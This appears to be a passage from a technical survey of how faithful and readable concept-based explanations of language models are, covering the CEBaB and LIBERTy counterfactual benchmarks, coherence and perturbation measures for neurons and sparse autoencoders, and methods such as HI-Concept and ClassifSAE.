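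The reference is somewhat uncertain. For 176 pairs of edits, both edits in the pair had the same original and the same goal, and their overall ratings mostly differed by no more than one star. This noise is modest, but the average effects are only one or two stars.

### Writing counterfactuals or finding them

The success of Approx suggested that a better substitute for the missing text might give a better explanation. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) tested two ways of finding a better substitute. In counterfactual generation, a language model rewrites the original text, changing one concept and leaving the confounders unchanged. (A confounder is a concept that influences both the one under study and the text.) The alternative is better matching, which the researchers report is up to 1,000 times faster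 because no text has to be generated when the explanation is needed.

They also gave a theoretical argument for both approaches. They argue that an explanation should at least be order-faithful, meaning that it ranks one change above another exactly when the first has the larger true causal effect. The scores can be on any scale. A method misdescribes a hiring model if it ranks gender above experience when experience has the larger effect, even if its scores look reasonable.

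Gat and colleagues prove that explanations from approximate counterfactuals are order-faithful if the counterfactuals give, on average, the same prediction as the real intervention would. Experiments are needed to check whether counterfactuals written by a language model meet this condition. Gat and colleagues also prove that methods using only observed data can't be relied on to be order-faithful. To any process that generates texts, they add a hidden confounder that leaves the observed data unchanged but reverses the order of two effects for some model. A method that uses only the observed data must give the same ranking in both cases, so one of its rankings is wrong.

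On CEBaB, rewriting the reviews with a language model gave lower errors than Approx or random matching. Averaged over five explained models and the three distances, the error was 0.32 when ChatGPT rewrote the reviews without examples and 0.30 with a few examples. It was 0.28 with T5, a much smaller model that the researchers trained on pairs of reviews and human edits. Approx had an error of 0.58 and random matching 0.66.

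The best matching method had an error of 0.52. It used an encoder, a model that turns texts into vectors, which the researchers trained to place a review close to its counterfactuals and far from reviews in which the wrong concept had changed. When they added the human-written counterfactuals to the pool of candidates, the error fell to 0.09. Much of the error in ordinary matching must therefore come from the pool, which seldom contains a review that differs in only one respect. Averaging over ten matches or ten rewrites instead of one reduced every method's error. Approx's error, for example, fell from 0.58 to 0.49.

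### How LIBERTy builds its pairs

In LIBERTy, released in January 2026, Toker and colleagues object that a human edit is only a guess at how the text would have read if a concept had been different. They wanted pairs of texts produced by a fully known process, so for each dataset they wrote a structural causal model, a set of equations that compute each concept from the concepts that influence it and random noise.

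In the dataset of job applications, for instance, education depends on race, age group and gender:

education = 0.4 × (race + age + gender) + noise

rounded to a whole number from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate). The other concepts have number codes as well, with 0 for a woman and 1 for a man. Take a woman whose race and age group both have code 1, and suppose the noise is 0.4. Her education is 0.4 × 2 + 0.4 = 1.2, which rounds to 1, a bachelor's degree.

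To find the counterfactual for gender, we keep the noise at 0.4, set gender to 1 and recalculate. Education is now 0.4 × 3 + 0.4 = 1.6, which rounds to 2, a master's degree. Work experience, socioeconomic status, volunteering and certificates depend on education directly or indirectly, so we recalculate them too, each with its original noise. The counterfactual applicant is a man with a master's degree. With noise of 0.2 instead of 0.4, the man would have a bachelor's degree, like the woman.

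GPT-4o then writes both texts from the two lists of concept values. It also receives a persona and a template, which are the same for both texts, but it does not receive the equations. For job applications, the persona contains a reason for choosing the career, a professional skill and a family anecdote, and the template is an outline taken from a real personal statement.

Toker and colleagues set GPT-4o's temperature to zero, so that it always picks the most likely next word. With random sampling, two runs might produce entirely different stories, and nobody could tell whether the story or the concept had changed the prediction. But without sampling, each list of concept values yields only one text, and all the texts sound alike. Varying the persona and template restores variety, and the researchers can hold both fixed when they change a concept.

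There are three datasets:

| Dataset | Text | What the explained model predicts | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | Interview with a nurse | No violence, verbal or physical | 1,317 |
| Disease detection | Post on a medical forum | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | 932 |
| CV screening | Personal statement | Not recommended, potential hire or recommended | 998 |

LIBERTy's texts average between 310 and 350 words, much longer than CEBaB's examples. The causal graph for workplace violence follows a published study of nurses in Minnesota. In disease detection, the arrows point in the opposite direction to those in the other two datasets, because the disease the model predicts causes the symptoms.

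Because generation is deterministic, LIBERTy can call the reference effect, f(x′) − f(x), exact, with no sampling error. But it is exact only for LIBERTy's generation process, which includes whatever else GPT-4o changes. In one published pair, the applicant's socioeconomic status goes from low to medium and no other listed concept changes, but the second statement adds claims about leading teams and boosting brand visibility. A screening model may respond to those claims, and the benchmark counts its response as an effect of socioeconomic status.

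### Two scores

LIBERTy's error distance is the mean of CEBaB's three distances. For a reference effect *r* and an estimate *m*, they are

L2 = ‖r − m‖, cosine distance = 1 − (r · m) / (‖r‖ ‖m‖), norm difference = | ‖r‖ − ‖m‖ |

Order-faithfulness compares the effects of two changes to the same text. It is the share of classes for which the first reference effect minus the second has the same sign as the first estimate minus the second.

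Here is an invented example with the three classes of the CV dataset, in the order not recommended, potential hire, recommended.

| Change | Reference effect | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's to master's | (−0.3, 0.1, 0.2) | (−0.2, 0, 0.2) |
| No volunteering to volunteering | (−0.1, 0, 0.1) | (−0.1, 0.1, 0) |

For education, the L2 distance is 0.14, the cosine distance is 0.06 and the norm difference is 0.09, so the error distance, which is their mean, is 0.10. For volunteering, the three values are 0.14, 0.50 and 0, so the error distance is 0.21. The estimate for volunteering has exactly the right size but assigns the gain to the wrong class, so only the L2 and cosine distances are above zero. The average error distance is 0.15.

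For order-faithfulness, the reference effects differ by (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1) and the estimates by (−0.1, −0.1, 0.2). The signs agree for the first and third classes, so the score is 0.67. If the method multiplied all its estimates by ten, order-faithfulness would still be 0.67, but the error distance would rise to 1.35. Order-faithfulness is therefore fairer to methods whose estimates aren't meant to be changes in probability.

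### What the methods achieved

Toker and colleagues explained five models. They trained DeBERTa-v3, T5 and Qwen-2.5 on 1,500 texts per dataset, and used Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o with instructions only. The explanation methods had another 500 texts, and neither set contained counterfactuals.

Five of the eight methods are forms of matching. Fine-tuned matching uses an encoder trained on the same prediction task as the explained models, and looks for the candidates whose vectors are most similar to the original's. Two others use a general sentence encoder and plain DeBERTa, neither of which is trained on that task. The fourth is Approx, which also appears in CEBaB and requires the labels to agree. The fifth, ConVecs, relaxes that requirement by comparing predicted probabilities for all the concepts. All five average over the three best matches.

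The sixth method is counterfactual generation, in which Gemini-1.5-Pro writes the counterfactuals. The seventh, LEACE, is a newer form of concept erasure. It computes in one step how to remove everything that a linear classifier could use to detect a concept, while changing the activations as little as possible. The concept's effect is then the difference between the model's outputs with and without the erasure. The eighth is ConceptSHAP, which the researchers tested only on rankings for whole datasets.

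The table gives the averages for single texts. A setting is one explained model on one dataset.

| Method | Error distance (lower is better) | Order-faithfulness (higher is better) | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned matching | 0.34 | 0.74 | 15 |
| ConVecs | 0.44 | 0.69 | 15 |
| Approx | 0.45 | 0.69 | 15 |
| Matching, sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 | 15 |
| Matching, plain DeBERTa | 0.51 | 0.64 | 15 |
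| Generated counterfactuals | 0.55 | 0.49 | 15 |
| LEACE | 0.65 | 0.46 | 3 |

LEACE's row isn't directly comparable with the others because the researchers ran LEACE only on disease detection, and only for the three models they had trained. Erasing a symptom has a clear meaning because a patient may not have it, but every applicant has an age. On those same three settings, generated counterfactuals average 0.59 and 0.47, close to LEACE's scores. Fine-tuned matching averages 0.29 and 0.79 there, so it still leads LEACE. For T5 alone, LEACE did better than generation on both scores.

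Fine-tuned matching has an advantage because its encoder is a DeBERTa model trained to predict the same labels as the explained models, one of which is also a DeBERTa. On that model it reaches 0.16 and 0.88, far better than on GPT-4o (0.48 and 0.70). Without the explained DeBERTa, its average error distance rises to 0.39. It still has a lower error than the runner-up, ConVecs, at 0.46, but by a smaller margin. In one setting, GPT-4o screening CVs, generated counterfactuals had the lowest error distance (0.43, against 0.50 for fine-tuned matching).

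The low order scores for generation may reflect ties. Generation scored 0.10 for Llama-3.1 on disease detection. Without ties, a method would have to reverse nearly every pair to score that low, and guessing signs at random would score about 0.5. More likely, many rewrites left Llama's prediction unchanged, and the measure counts a tie as a disagreement whenever the reference effects differ.

A concept's importance across a whole dataset is the sum of its absolute causal effects. Each method is scored by the share of concept pairs it puts in the right order. ConceptSHAP averages 0.41 over nine settings, where a random ranking would get about 0.5 and fine-tuned matching gets 0.87. ConceptSHAP does poorly partly because the importance scores it assigns divide up credit for accuracy, while the test measures changes in the output.

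Even the best method, fine-tuned matching, makes mistakes that would matter to a user. When GPT-4o screens CVs, the three concepts with the largest effects are work experience, education and race. Fine-tuned matching ranks education, work experience and age highest, so an auditor who looked only at its top three would miss the effect of race.

Toker and colleagues also use the reference effects to compare the models. They find that GPT-4o and Llama respond less to demographic concepts than the trained models do, and suggest that the developers' later training to reduce bias explains this. The weaker response holds for CV screening, but in the interviews with nurses, GPT-4o responds more strongly to race than any of the other four models. An effect of race in LIBERTy also includes the effect of any education or experience that changes with it, so it is broader than what many people mean by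 racial bias.

### Why rewriting wins on one benchmark and loses on the other

On CEBaB, rewriting had roughly half the error of matching. On LIBERTy, every form of matching did better than rewriting on average. Toker and colleagues attribute this difference to the references. CEBaB's are human edits that change a few words of a short review, and a language model given the same task makes similar changes. The model may score well because it edits the way people do, whether or not either kind of edit shows how the text would really have turned out. LIBERTy's references come from the equations, which the rewriting model doesn't have access to. Matching avoids this problem because its candidates come from the same process as the test texts.

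The earlier results fit this account. The best generator on CEBaB was the small T5, which was trained on human edits. Gat and colleagues built a second benchmark, on tweets, in which GPT-4 wrote the reference counterfactuals by editing. Rewriting with ChatGPT had the lowest error there, at 0.39, compared with 0.59 for the best matching method.

Part of the difference is that the benchmarks measure different effects. CEBaB's editors held everything else constant. In LIBERTy, changing an applicant's gender may also change their degree, which makes education a mediator, a concept through which gender affects the text. Gemini could not infer from a personal statement that being a man adds 0.4 to one's education. The simple rewrite could be more useful to an auditor who wants to know how the screening model treats two applicants who differ only in gender, but it counts as wrong under LIBERTy.

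But mediators can't fully explain this, because generation had its worst scores (0.67 and 0.36) in disease detection, where changing dizziness, fever, weakness, facial pain or headache alters no other symptom. Another difference is that GPT-4o writes each counterfactual from scratch using the persona and template, whereas Gemini edits an existing text. The reference effect therefore includes the effect on the model's output of many small wording changes that a careful editor would avoid.

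The instructions given to Gemini probably made little difference. Toker and colleagues compared four prompts on CV screening with the three trained models, and chose the one that told Gemini which concepts must stay fixed and which might change. They describe it as the best of the four, but in their own results it scored 0.57 (lower is better) and 0.54 (higher is better), while a prompt that listed all the concepts and mentioned that some might need adjusting scored 0.54 and 0.58. Fine-tuned matching did much better than both on the same settings, with 0.28 and 0.79.

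Matching with an encoder trained on the prediction task clearly works best on LIBERTy, but when Gat and colleagues tried it on CEBaB, it did no better than random matching (0.66 for both). This difference remains unexplained. Toker and colleagues suggest that such an encoder learns which texts are alike for the purposes of the task, but that should have helped with CEBaB's restaurant reviews as well. Training the encoder on star ratings might even do harm, because it will tend to pair a review with another of the same rating and so hide the effect being measured. The two studies used different encoders and numbers of matches, and nobody has yet varied these one at a time.

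### The objection that it is all synthetic

GPT-4o wrote LIBERTy's texts, and its causal graphs are invented or simplified. For example, race enters the education equation as a number from 0 to 3, which is not a realistic way to model it. A method that does well on LIBERTy might therefore do badly on real applications.

Toker and colleagues reply that the benchmark doesn't have to describe the world accurately. An explanation's faithfulness is judged against the model, which may have learned real causes, invented ones or accidental correlations. The test needs a precise intervention and a record of how the model responded. They add that language models now write a growing share of the text that other models process.

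Thirteen annotators also checked the texts. They found 94.2 per cent of the intended concept values and rated the pairs 4.44 out of 5 for plausibility as a text and its counterfactual. CV screening did worst, at 84.7 per cent and 4.07. The researchers suspect that GPT-4o filters socially sensitive details. If so, some CV pairs that should differ in a sensitive concept may hardly differ in the text, which weakens the dataset where it would be most useful.

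The reply answers the complaint about unrealistic graphs but is less convincing on whether the ranking of methods carries over to other texts. Matching works well on LIBERTy partly because the candidate pool and the test texts share the same author, kinds of template and equations. A company with a few hundred real applications, collected over several years and for different jobs, would have a much less uniform pool. On CEBaB, the only one of these benchmarks with human-written texts and edits, the ranking is reversed. For now, someone choosing between matching and rewriting should first decide whether to let related concepts change along with the one being studied, and then test both methods on a small set of pairs from their own data.

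### Concepts need names in advance

These benchmarks can score a method only on concepts that somebody has named and knows how to change. CEBaB has four, and LIBERTy has seven or eight per dataset. If a classifier for restaurant reviews reacts to the length of the review or to the name of a city, no pair in CEBaB isolates that effect, so missing it doesn't lower a method's score.

Gat and colleagues acknowledge that their methods need a causal graph, usually from an expert, and that matching needs candidates labelled for the concept. The labels are the smaller problem, since the matching method's error hardly changed when ChatGPT supplied them instead of people. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, by Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), also starts from a fixed set of concepts and a causal model of them. It estimates how likely a change of concept is to be sufficient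 to change an image classifier's prediction. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) presents a method that attempts to automate the whole procedure by discovering concepts, generating chains of counterfactuals, rejecting unfaithful ones and inferring a graph of how the explained model connects the concepts to its prediction.

This kind of automation could add more concepts to test, but someone would still have to match a direction found by SVD or a sparse autoencoder to one of those concepts before scoring it. The alternative is to change the direction's value in the activations without editing the text.

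## Comparing by perturbation and word coherence, and testing the measures themselves

Changing a concept's value in the activations works for discovered directions as well as named ones, and Li and colleagues used this in 2024 to compare methods. They explained Pythia-70M, a six-layer language model with 70 million parameters, mainly at its third layer, and checked their findings on GPT-2 small, which has 124 million. Both models are tiny by current standards, so their ranking of methods is now mostly of historical interest. Their procedure remains more useful because they tested their measures before relying on them.

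The same measures can apply to TCAV, sparse autoencoders and real neurons because every concept is treated as a virtual neuron, which turns a list of activations into a single value.

### Nudging and removing a concept

Pythia predicts the next token (a word or word piece), so its output is a score for every token in its vocabulary. To measure a concept's faithfulness, Li and colleagues change the activations at each token of a text, run the rest of the model, and record how much the output changes. They then average over tokens, giving more weight to those where the concept is strongly active.

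They change the activations in two ways. A nudge is a tiny step in the direction that raises the concept's value fastest, which amounts to the gradient that TCAV uses. Removal brings the value down to zero while moving the activations as little as possible. If *h* is the list of activations at one token and the concept's value is v · h, the activations after removal are

h′ = h − (v · h / v · v) v

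If h = (3, 1) and v = (1, 1), then v · h = 4 and v · v = 2, so we subtract 2 × (1, 1) and get h′ = (1, −1). The concept's value is now 1 − 1 = 0. Setting both activations to zero would also remove the concept, but it would move h a distance of 3.16 instead of 2.83.

The formula comes from minimising ‖h′ − h‖² under the condition v · h′ = 0. With a Lagrange multiplier λ, the minimum satisfies 2(h′ − h) + λv = 0, so h′ must be h minus some multiple of v, and the condition determines the multiple. A sparse autoencoder also has an offset b, so the formula uses v · h + b in place of v · h, and it leaves the activations unchanged if the concept is already inactive. With b = −1, the example gives (1.5, −0.5).

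Suppose the rest of the model gives the token "tooth" the score 2h₁ + h₂. Removal lowers that score from 7 to 1. A nudge of length ε raises it by 2.12ε, whatever the activations are. If the concept were twice as strong in the text, the effect of removal would double, but the effect of the nudge would not change. Nudging therefore measures how sensitive the model is to a concept, while removal also depends on how much of the concept is present.

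Li and colleagues measured the change in output in four ways: the change in the model's loss, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions across the whole vocabulary, the change in the score of the correct next token, and the change in the score of the token the model had predicted. They left out the combination of nudges and divergence because it would have been too slow, leaving seven measures of faithfulness.

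Removing a concept can also change other concepts. In the example, a concept measured by the first neuron alone falls from 3 to 1. The new activations may also be impossible. The neurons in this study are outputs of GELU, which never goes below about −0.17, so the real model could not produce the −1 in (1, −1). Removing a single neuron only sets it to zero, which is an ordinary value. If TCAV or an autoencoder shows a larger effect, part of it could therefore come from putting the model into states that never occurred in training.

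Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, raise both objections to deletion tests on image models and leave such tests out of their benchmark. Instead, they predict every class score as a weighted sum of the concept values and measure the error. To check this measure, they built three explanations whose ranking they knew in advance. The first used the weights of the model's last layer, so it was perfect. The second kept those directions but had random importance scores, and the third was entirely random. The measured error was zero for the perfect explanation and large for the other two.

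The completeness score of Yeh and colleagues did badly on the same check. Its extra network reproduced the model's top answer for 9 per cent of the images when given the perfect explanation and for 98 per cent when given random concepts. But Kumar and Ahuja's measure relies on the last layer being linear, so it could not have replaced removal at Pythia's third layer.

The change in output that Li and colleagues measure is also closer to the influence of a concept than to the faithfulness of an explanation. If an explanation correctly gives a concept almost no weight, it is faithful on that point, but the concept will get a low score because removing it barely changes the output.

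### Do the words belong together?

To measure how readable a concept is, Li and colleagues borrow an idea from topic modelling, where researchers judge an automatically discovered topic by whether its words belong together. On the input side, they run texts through the model, find the tokens where the concept is most active, and delete the surrounding words one at a time to see which matter most for that activation. On the output side, they set the activations so that only this concept is strong and collect the tokens the model then gives the highest probability.

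The coherence of either list is the average similarity over all pairs of words. The most successful version compares embeddings, the vectors the explained model uses to represent tokens, by the cosine of the angle between them. For example, with invented embeddings of (2, 1) for "north", (1, 2) for "south" and (1, 1) for "west", the three cosines are 0.80, 0.95 and 0.95, and the coherence is 0.90. Replacing "west" with "task" at (2, −1) lowers the coherence to 0.47. A second version uses the distance between the embeddings, which depends on their length as well as their direction.

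Two older measures, UCI and UMass, count how often words occur together in a corpus. UCI, for example, is

log [P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))]

with a small constant to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. Such counts can miss obvious groups. One concept responded to "north", "west", "east" and "southern". It came first out of 200 concepts by cosine similarity and 172nd by UCI, largely because a text that mentions one compass direction often mentions no other.

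All these measures require few resources, so they can use more than 2,000 texts per concept. Li and colleagues put the limit at under 100 for scoring by a language model and under 20 for a human rater.

### Labels that predict activations

The language-model score they compared against comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). One language model, the explainer, is given texts with each token marked from 0 to 10 for how strongly the neuron responded to it, and writes a one-sentence label. In an example from the instructions, "warm" is marked 2, "affecting" is marked 6, and the label is "present tense verbs ending in 'ing'". Another model is then given the label and texts without numbers, and predicts the activations. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. If the real activations on four tokens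 are 0, 0, 6, 0 and the predictions are 0, 0, 3, 0, the score is 1, the maximum, because correlation ignores scale.

Bills and colleagues call the predicting model a simulator, but it simulates only the neuron's activations, not the explained model's output, so the score does not measure simulatability. A label can be enough to predict a neuron's activations perfectly even if the neuron has no influence on any output. OpenAI's announcement of the study gives the example of a neuron that responds to full stops. The neuron might cause the model to capitalise the next word or help it count sentences, and the label "full stops" would score equally well in both cases.

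Bills and colleagues proposed a test that replaces the neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measures how much the model's output changes (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024, *Automated Interpretability*). The score is 1 if nothing changes and 0 if the change is as large as when the neuron's activation is fixed at its average. Because this test took a lot of computation, they mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

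The researchers scored labels for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Most labels scored poorly, and only just over 1,000, or about one in 300, reached 0.8. In layer 10, the average neuron scored 0.147, while directions optimised for the score averaged 0.718. Single neurons may therefore be hard to label because they are the wrong units to label, although a high score is less impressive for directions chosen to maximise it.

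*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested these labels more strictly by checking whether a neuron responds to all texts that fit its label and to no others, and whether it carries the labelled concept's effect on the output. Even the most confident labels had high error rates and little or no causal effect. So the correlation can be high even when a label is wrong about many texts and gives no useful information about what the neuron does.

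### Repeatability and consistency

Li and colleagues had seven measures of faithfulness, six of coherence and the language-model score, so they could have ranked the methods in many ways. They first tested the measures themselves on 100 random neurons and 100 random autoencoder concepts, using techniques from psychometrics, the study of how to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence.

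Li and colleagues first tested repeatability by computing each measure twice for every concept and requiring a correlation of at least 0.9 between the two runs. The language-model score fell short. The other measures are deterministic, so they passed automatically, which is no evidence that they measure the right thing. The failure also applies to only one version of the language-model score. OpenAI's service no longer supplied the token probabilities that the original procedure used, so Li's team had GPT-4 Turbo write out its predictions, which adds randomness. Averaging several runs would reduce the randomness, but the score already cost about a dollar per concept.

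Next they split the texts into ten batches and checked whether each measure gave similar results across them. For this they used Cronbach's alpha, which for *J* batches is

α = J/(J − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances within each batch / variance of the summed scores)

where all the variances are taken across concepts. If two batches both give three concepts the scores 1, 2 and 3, alpha is 1. If the second batch gives them 1, 3 and 2, alpha falls to 0.67. The threshold was again 0.9, and three measures missed it: UCI, UMass, and the nudge measured by the change in loss. The trouble with the last one may be that training has already pushed the average gradient of the loss towards zero, leaving mostly noise.

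### Agreement with people and with each other

Four measures had now failed. To test whether the others measured what they were supposed to, the researchers recruited three people at their own institution to rate the 200 concepts without knowing which method had produced them. Each person rated the input side and the output side of each concept separately, from 1 to 5. The raters agreed well. Their average Kendall correlation, which compares how two raters order pairs of concepts, was 0.77 for inputs and 0.75 for outputs.

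The table shows how closely the automatic measures matched the ratings. It includes the language-model score, which Li and colleagues kept for comparison although it had failed the repeatability test.

| Measure | Ratings | Kendall | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity, input words | Input | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Language-model score | Input | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Embedding distance, input words | Input | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
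| Cosine similarity, output words | Output | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Embedding distance, output words | Output | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

Li and colleagues conclude that cosine similarity agrees with people better than the language-model score does. On the input side, the two are effectively tied, since each is ahead on at least one of the three correlations and the gaps are no larger than 0.03. The language-model score is also noisy, so a steadier version might beat cosine similarity. The better argument for cosine similarity is that it performs about as well for a small fraction of the cost. On the output side, the language-model score had almost no correlation with the ratings (0.09 to 0.12), but it was never designed to measure that side.

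The setup may also have favored cosine similarity. Along with ten sentences showing the concept's activations, the raters saw the 20 tokens that most influenced the concept and the 20 it promoted most. These token lists are very close to what the coherence measures score. The raters judged whether a concept looked understandable, but nobody checked whether they could use it to predict anything.

The last test checked whether measures of the same thing agree with each other and measures of different things do not. The six remaining faithfulness measures had an average Kendall correlation of about 0.47, raised by two of the fifteen pairs, which had correlations of around 0.9. The measures in each of those two pairs differ only in whether they track the correct token or the predicted one, and a good language model usually predicts the correct token. Removal measured by divergence had a correlation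 of only 0.17 with either of the nudge measures, but 0.30 with the coherence of the input words, which is supposed to measure something else. Whether one method appears "more faithful" than another may therefore depend on which measure the researcher picked.

Input and output coherence were almost uncorrelated (0.14 or less). A concept can respond to related words and promote unrelated ones, or the reverse, so a list of its top words is weak evidence of how it affects the output.

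*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tests measures without raters by damaging a correct label and checking whether the score falls. Its example is a neuron that responds to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "animal" is too broad, but it covers every picture that activates the neuron, so a measure that uses only those pictures gives "animal" and "pet" the same perfect score. A measure based only on the share of pictures fitting the label that activate the neuron gives a perfect score to "dog", which is too narrow. Intersection over union divides the number of pictures that fit the label and activate the neuron by the number that do either. It gives "pet" 1, "dog" 0.67 and "animal" 0.5.

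Oikarinen and colleagues ran two such tests on 18 measures. One randomly deletes half the correct labels, and the other adds extra labels. Five measures passed both, including ordinary correlation. The correlation that Bills and colleagues used for their more encouraging results did not pass both, because they computed it on a mixture of random texts and the texts that activate the neuron most. Sampling this way saves money, since most neurons are inactive on most texts, but it made the score less able to tell a good label from a bad one.

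### TCAV, autoencoders and neurons

When Li and colleagues compared the three methods, TCAV came first on the automatic measures they report, the sparse autoencoder second and neurons last. The human ratings differed much less between methods, partly because the raters mostly gave scores between 2 and 4.

TCAV's first place rests on a single concept, which the researchers trained to separate harmful questions from random texts. They compared it with averages over 100 random autoencoder concepts and 100 random neurons. The topic they chose has an obvious vocabulary, and the concept's words include "fraudulent", "violence" and "stealing". A random sample of autoencoder concepts contains both good and bad ones. One from the top tenth has the compass directions as its words, while one from the bottom tenth has "task", "carbohydrates", "radiation" and "musician". The comparison therefore mostly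 shows that a hand-picked concept is better than the average one.

Testing only one concept also can't show how much TCAV's scores vary between concepts. TCAV might score far worse on a concept such as irony, which has no vocabulary of its own. A fairer design would train TCAV on a few dozen concepts of varying difficulty and compare each with the autoencoder concept and the neuron that best match it on separate texts. The average over a random sample matters only for discovering concepts, which TCAV does not attempt.

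The comparison between autoencoder and neurons is fairer, because the samples are equally large and random, and the autoencoder was trained on the activations of the same neurons. But it covers only one type of autoencoder on very small models, and two other studies support using neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a circuit needs no more neurons than autoencoder concepts. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) could keep eight components at one position in a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small, set all the others there to zero, and still get the same next token. Both results concern how many units are needed, so they leave open whether people can understand those units more easily than Li and colleagues found.

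### Coherence in later work

Coherence measures have stayed in use because they take little compute. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) applies the same average cosine similarity to the tokens that a concept promotes. It also measures how similarly the tokens are spelled, which can detect a concept for words that share an ending even if their meanings differ. Le Bail and colleagues compare whole sentences instead of words.

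Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, are less convinced by embeddings. They also object to label-based scores, because a low score may mean either a poor label or a poor concept. They instead test whether a person or model can pick out the intruder among five short passages, four that activate the concept and one that doesn't. On 56 autoencoder concepts, people found the intruder 65 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on the same concepts had a correlation of 0.84 with the human results. The correlation was only 0.48 for a measure based on embeddings, which checks whether the activating passages lie close together.

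This does not directly contradict Li and colleagues, who compared the embeddings of individual words. Paulo and Belrose embedded whole passages with a small general-purpose model, and they suspect that it gave too little weight to the words that activated the concept. Their result still shows that a language model can track human judgement closely when the task is simple enough, so the weak repeatability of one labelling procedure is no reason to stop using language models as judges.

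Cosine similarities also mean different things in different embedding spaces. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) measured the average similarity between pictures in three image encoders and got 0.07 for DINOv3, 0.33 for BLIP2 and 0.52 for CLIP. Coherence scores followed the same order, so a concept can look more coherent merely because the encoder gives all pictures similar embeddings. The paper proposes comparing which other concepts are active on the same inputs, which needs no embeddings. Li and colleagues' ranking is unaffected because all three methods explained the same model with the same embeddings, but their coherence scores for Pythia and GPT-2 are not comparable.

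Embeddings also miss some kinds of concept. Oskin traced what activates individual neurons and found that only a little over a quarter of it falls on tokens that the embeddings group into a category. Much of the rest falls into grammatical classes that the embeddings don't capture. Li and colleagues told their raters to count a grammatical pattern as readable, just like a topic, but cosine similarity would probably give many such concepts a low score. A comparison based on cosine similarity would then favour extraction methods that find topics over those that find grammar.

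## Comparing five extraction methods on text classifiers

Le Bail and colleagues (2025, revised March 2026) apply perturbation and coherence tests to text classifiers, on a larger scale than Li and colleagues. They explain seven models: BERT, DeBERTa-v3, two sizes of Pythia, GPT-J, and the instruction-following versions of Mistral and Llama. Each model classifies texts from four datasets. AG News contains news articles in four classes (world, sports, business, and science and technology), and IMDB contains positive and negative film reviews. The other two contain tweets, labelled for offensiveness in one and sentiment in the other.

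The five extraction methods are ICA, ConceptSHAP, an ordinary TopK autoencoder, HI-Concept and ClassifSAE, which the researchers developed themselves. ConceptSHAP here means Yeh and colleagues' whole procedure for finding concepts, not just their Shapley weights.

### How HI-Concept and ClassifSAE learn their concepts

Zhao, Joty and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, noticed that ConceptSHAP's concepts can predict a model's output well although removing one of them changes almost nothing. HI-Concept keeps ConceptSHAP's extra network for rebuilding the activations. It adds a term that rewards accurate rebuilding and another called the causal loss:

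L = −Σ | g(r(u without concept i)) − g(r(u)) |

Here *u* holds the concept values for a text, *r* is the rebuilding network, *g* is the rest of the model being explained, and the sum runs over texts and removed concepts. Because of the minus sign, training lowers the loss by making the output change more when a concept is removed.

This aim conflicts with accurate reconstruction, so Zhao and colleagues wait until halfway through training to turn on the causal loss, then update only the concept directions. They randomly remove each concept with probability 0.2, except for one "context concept", which they keep to hold information that helps reconstruction but has little influence on the output.

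They tested the causal loss with BERT on AG News. Without it, removing one concept changed the share of BERT's predictions that the concepts reproduced by an average of 3.0 percentage points. With it, the change was 10.5 points, and the full set of concepts still reproduced 99.9 per cent of the predictions. Large effects are easy to get if the rebuilt predictions don't have to match the originals. When the researchers dropped the term that makes them match, instead of the causal loss, the change rose to 17.4 points, but the full set reproduced only 68 per cent of the predictions.

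ClassifSAE is a TopK autoencoder with two additions. Le Bail and colleagues reserve 20 of its concepts and train a linear classifier to reproduce the explained model's predicted label using only those 20. They train the classifier and the autoencoder jointly, which pushes the information that matters for the label into the reserved concepts. The remaining concepts only help to rebuild the activations, and the researchers set them to zero after training.

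The second addition penalises a concept for being active in more than 10 per cent of the texts in a training batch, which is 50 in a batch of 500. If a concept is active in 60 texts, its ten weakest activations are added to the loss. The method uses a penalty rather than a hard cut because a batch may contain an unusual number of texts on one subject.

### What the comparison held equal

All five methods explain the same layer of each model, learn from the same training texts and may use 20 concepts. But they don't get the same information.

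| Method | What training uses | How it arrives at 20 concepts | Limit on activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | Activations | Extracts 20 | None |
| ConceptSHAP | Activations and the model's outputs | Extracts 20 | Small values become zero |
| HI-Concept | Activations and the model's outputs | Extracts 20 | Small values become zero |
| TopK autoencoder | Activations | A logistic classifier picks 20 afterwards | Ten active at a time |
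| ClassifSAE | Activations and predicted labels | Reserves 20 from the start | Ten active at a time, and a penalty above 10 per cent of texts |

A method can legitimately use the model's own predictions, since the explanation is about them. But doing so gives it an advantage in any test of influence on those predictions, and HI-Concept trains on something very close to the test itself.

Using 20 concepts does not suit every method equally. For Pythia-1B, the ordinary autoencoder learns 4,096 concepts and then keeps only 20, although its training does nothing to concentrate the useful information in so few. Twenty may be too many for HI-Concept. Zhao and colleagues used ten in their main experiments, and training failed on AG News with 50 or 100.

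The methods also differed in how much they were tuned. Le Bail and colleagues chose settings that gave the most influential and interpretable concepts while still reproducing over 90 per cent of predictions, so they tuned for the qualities they later scored. ClassifSAE has weights for three loss terms to adjust, whereas ICA ran with fixed settings.

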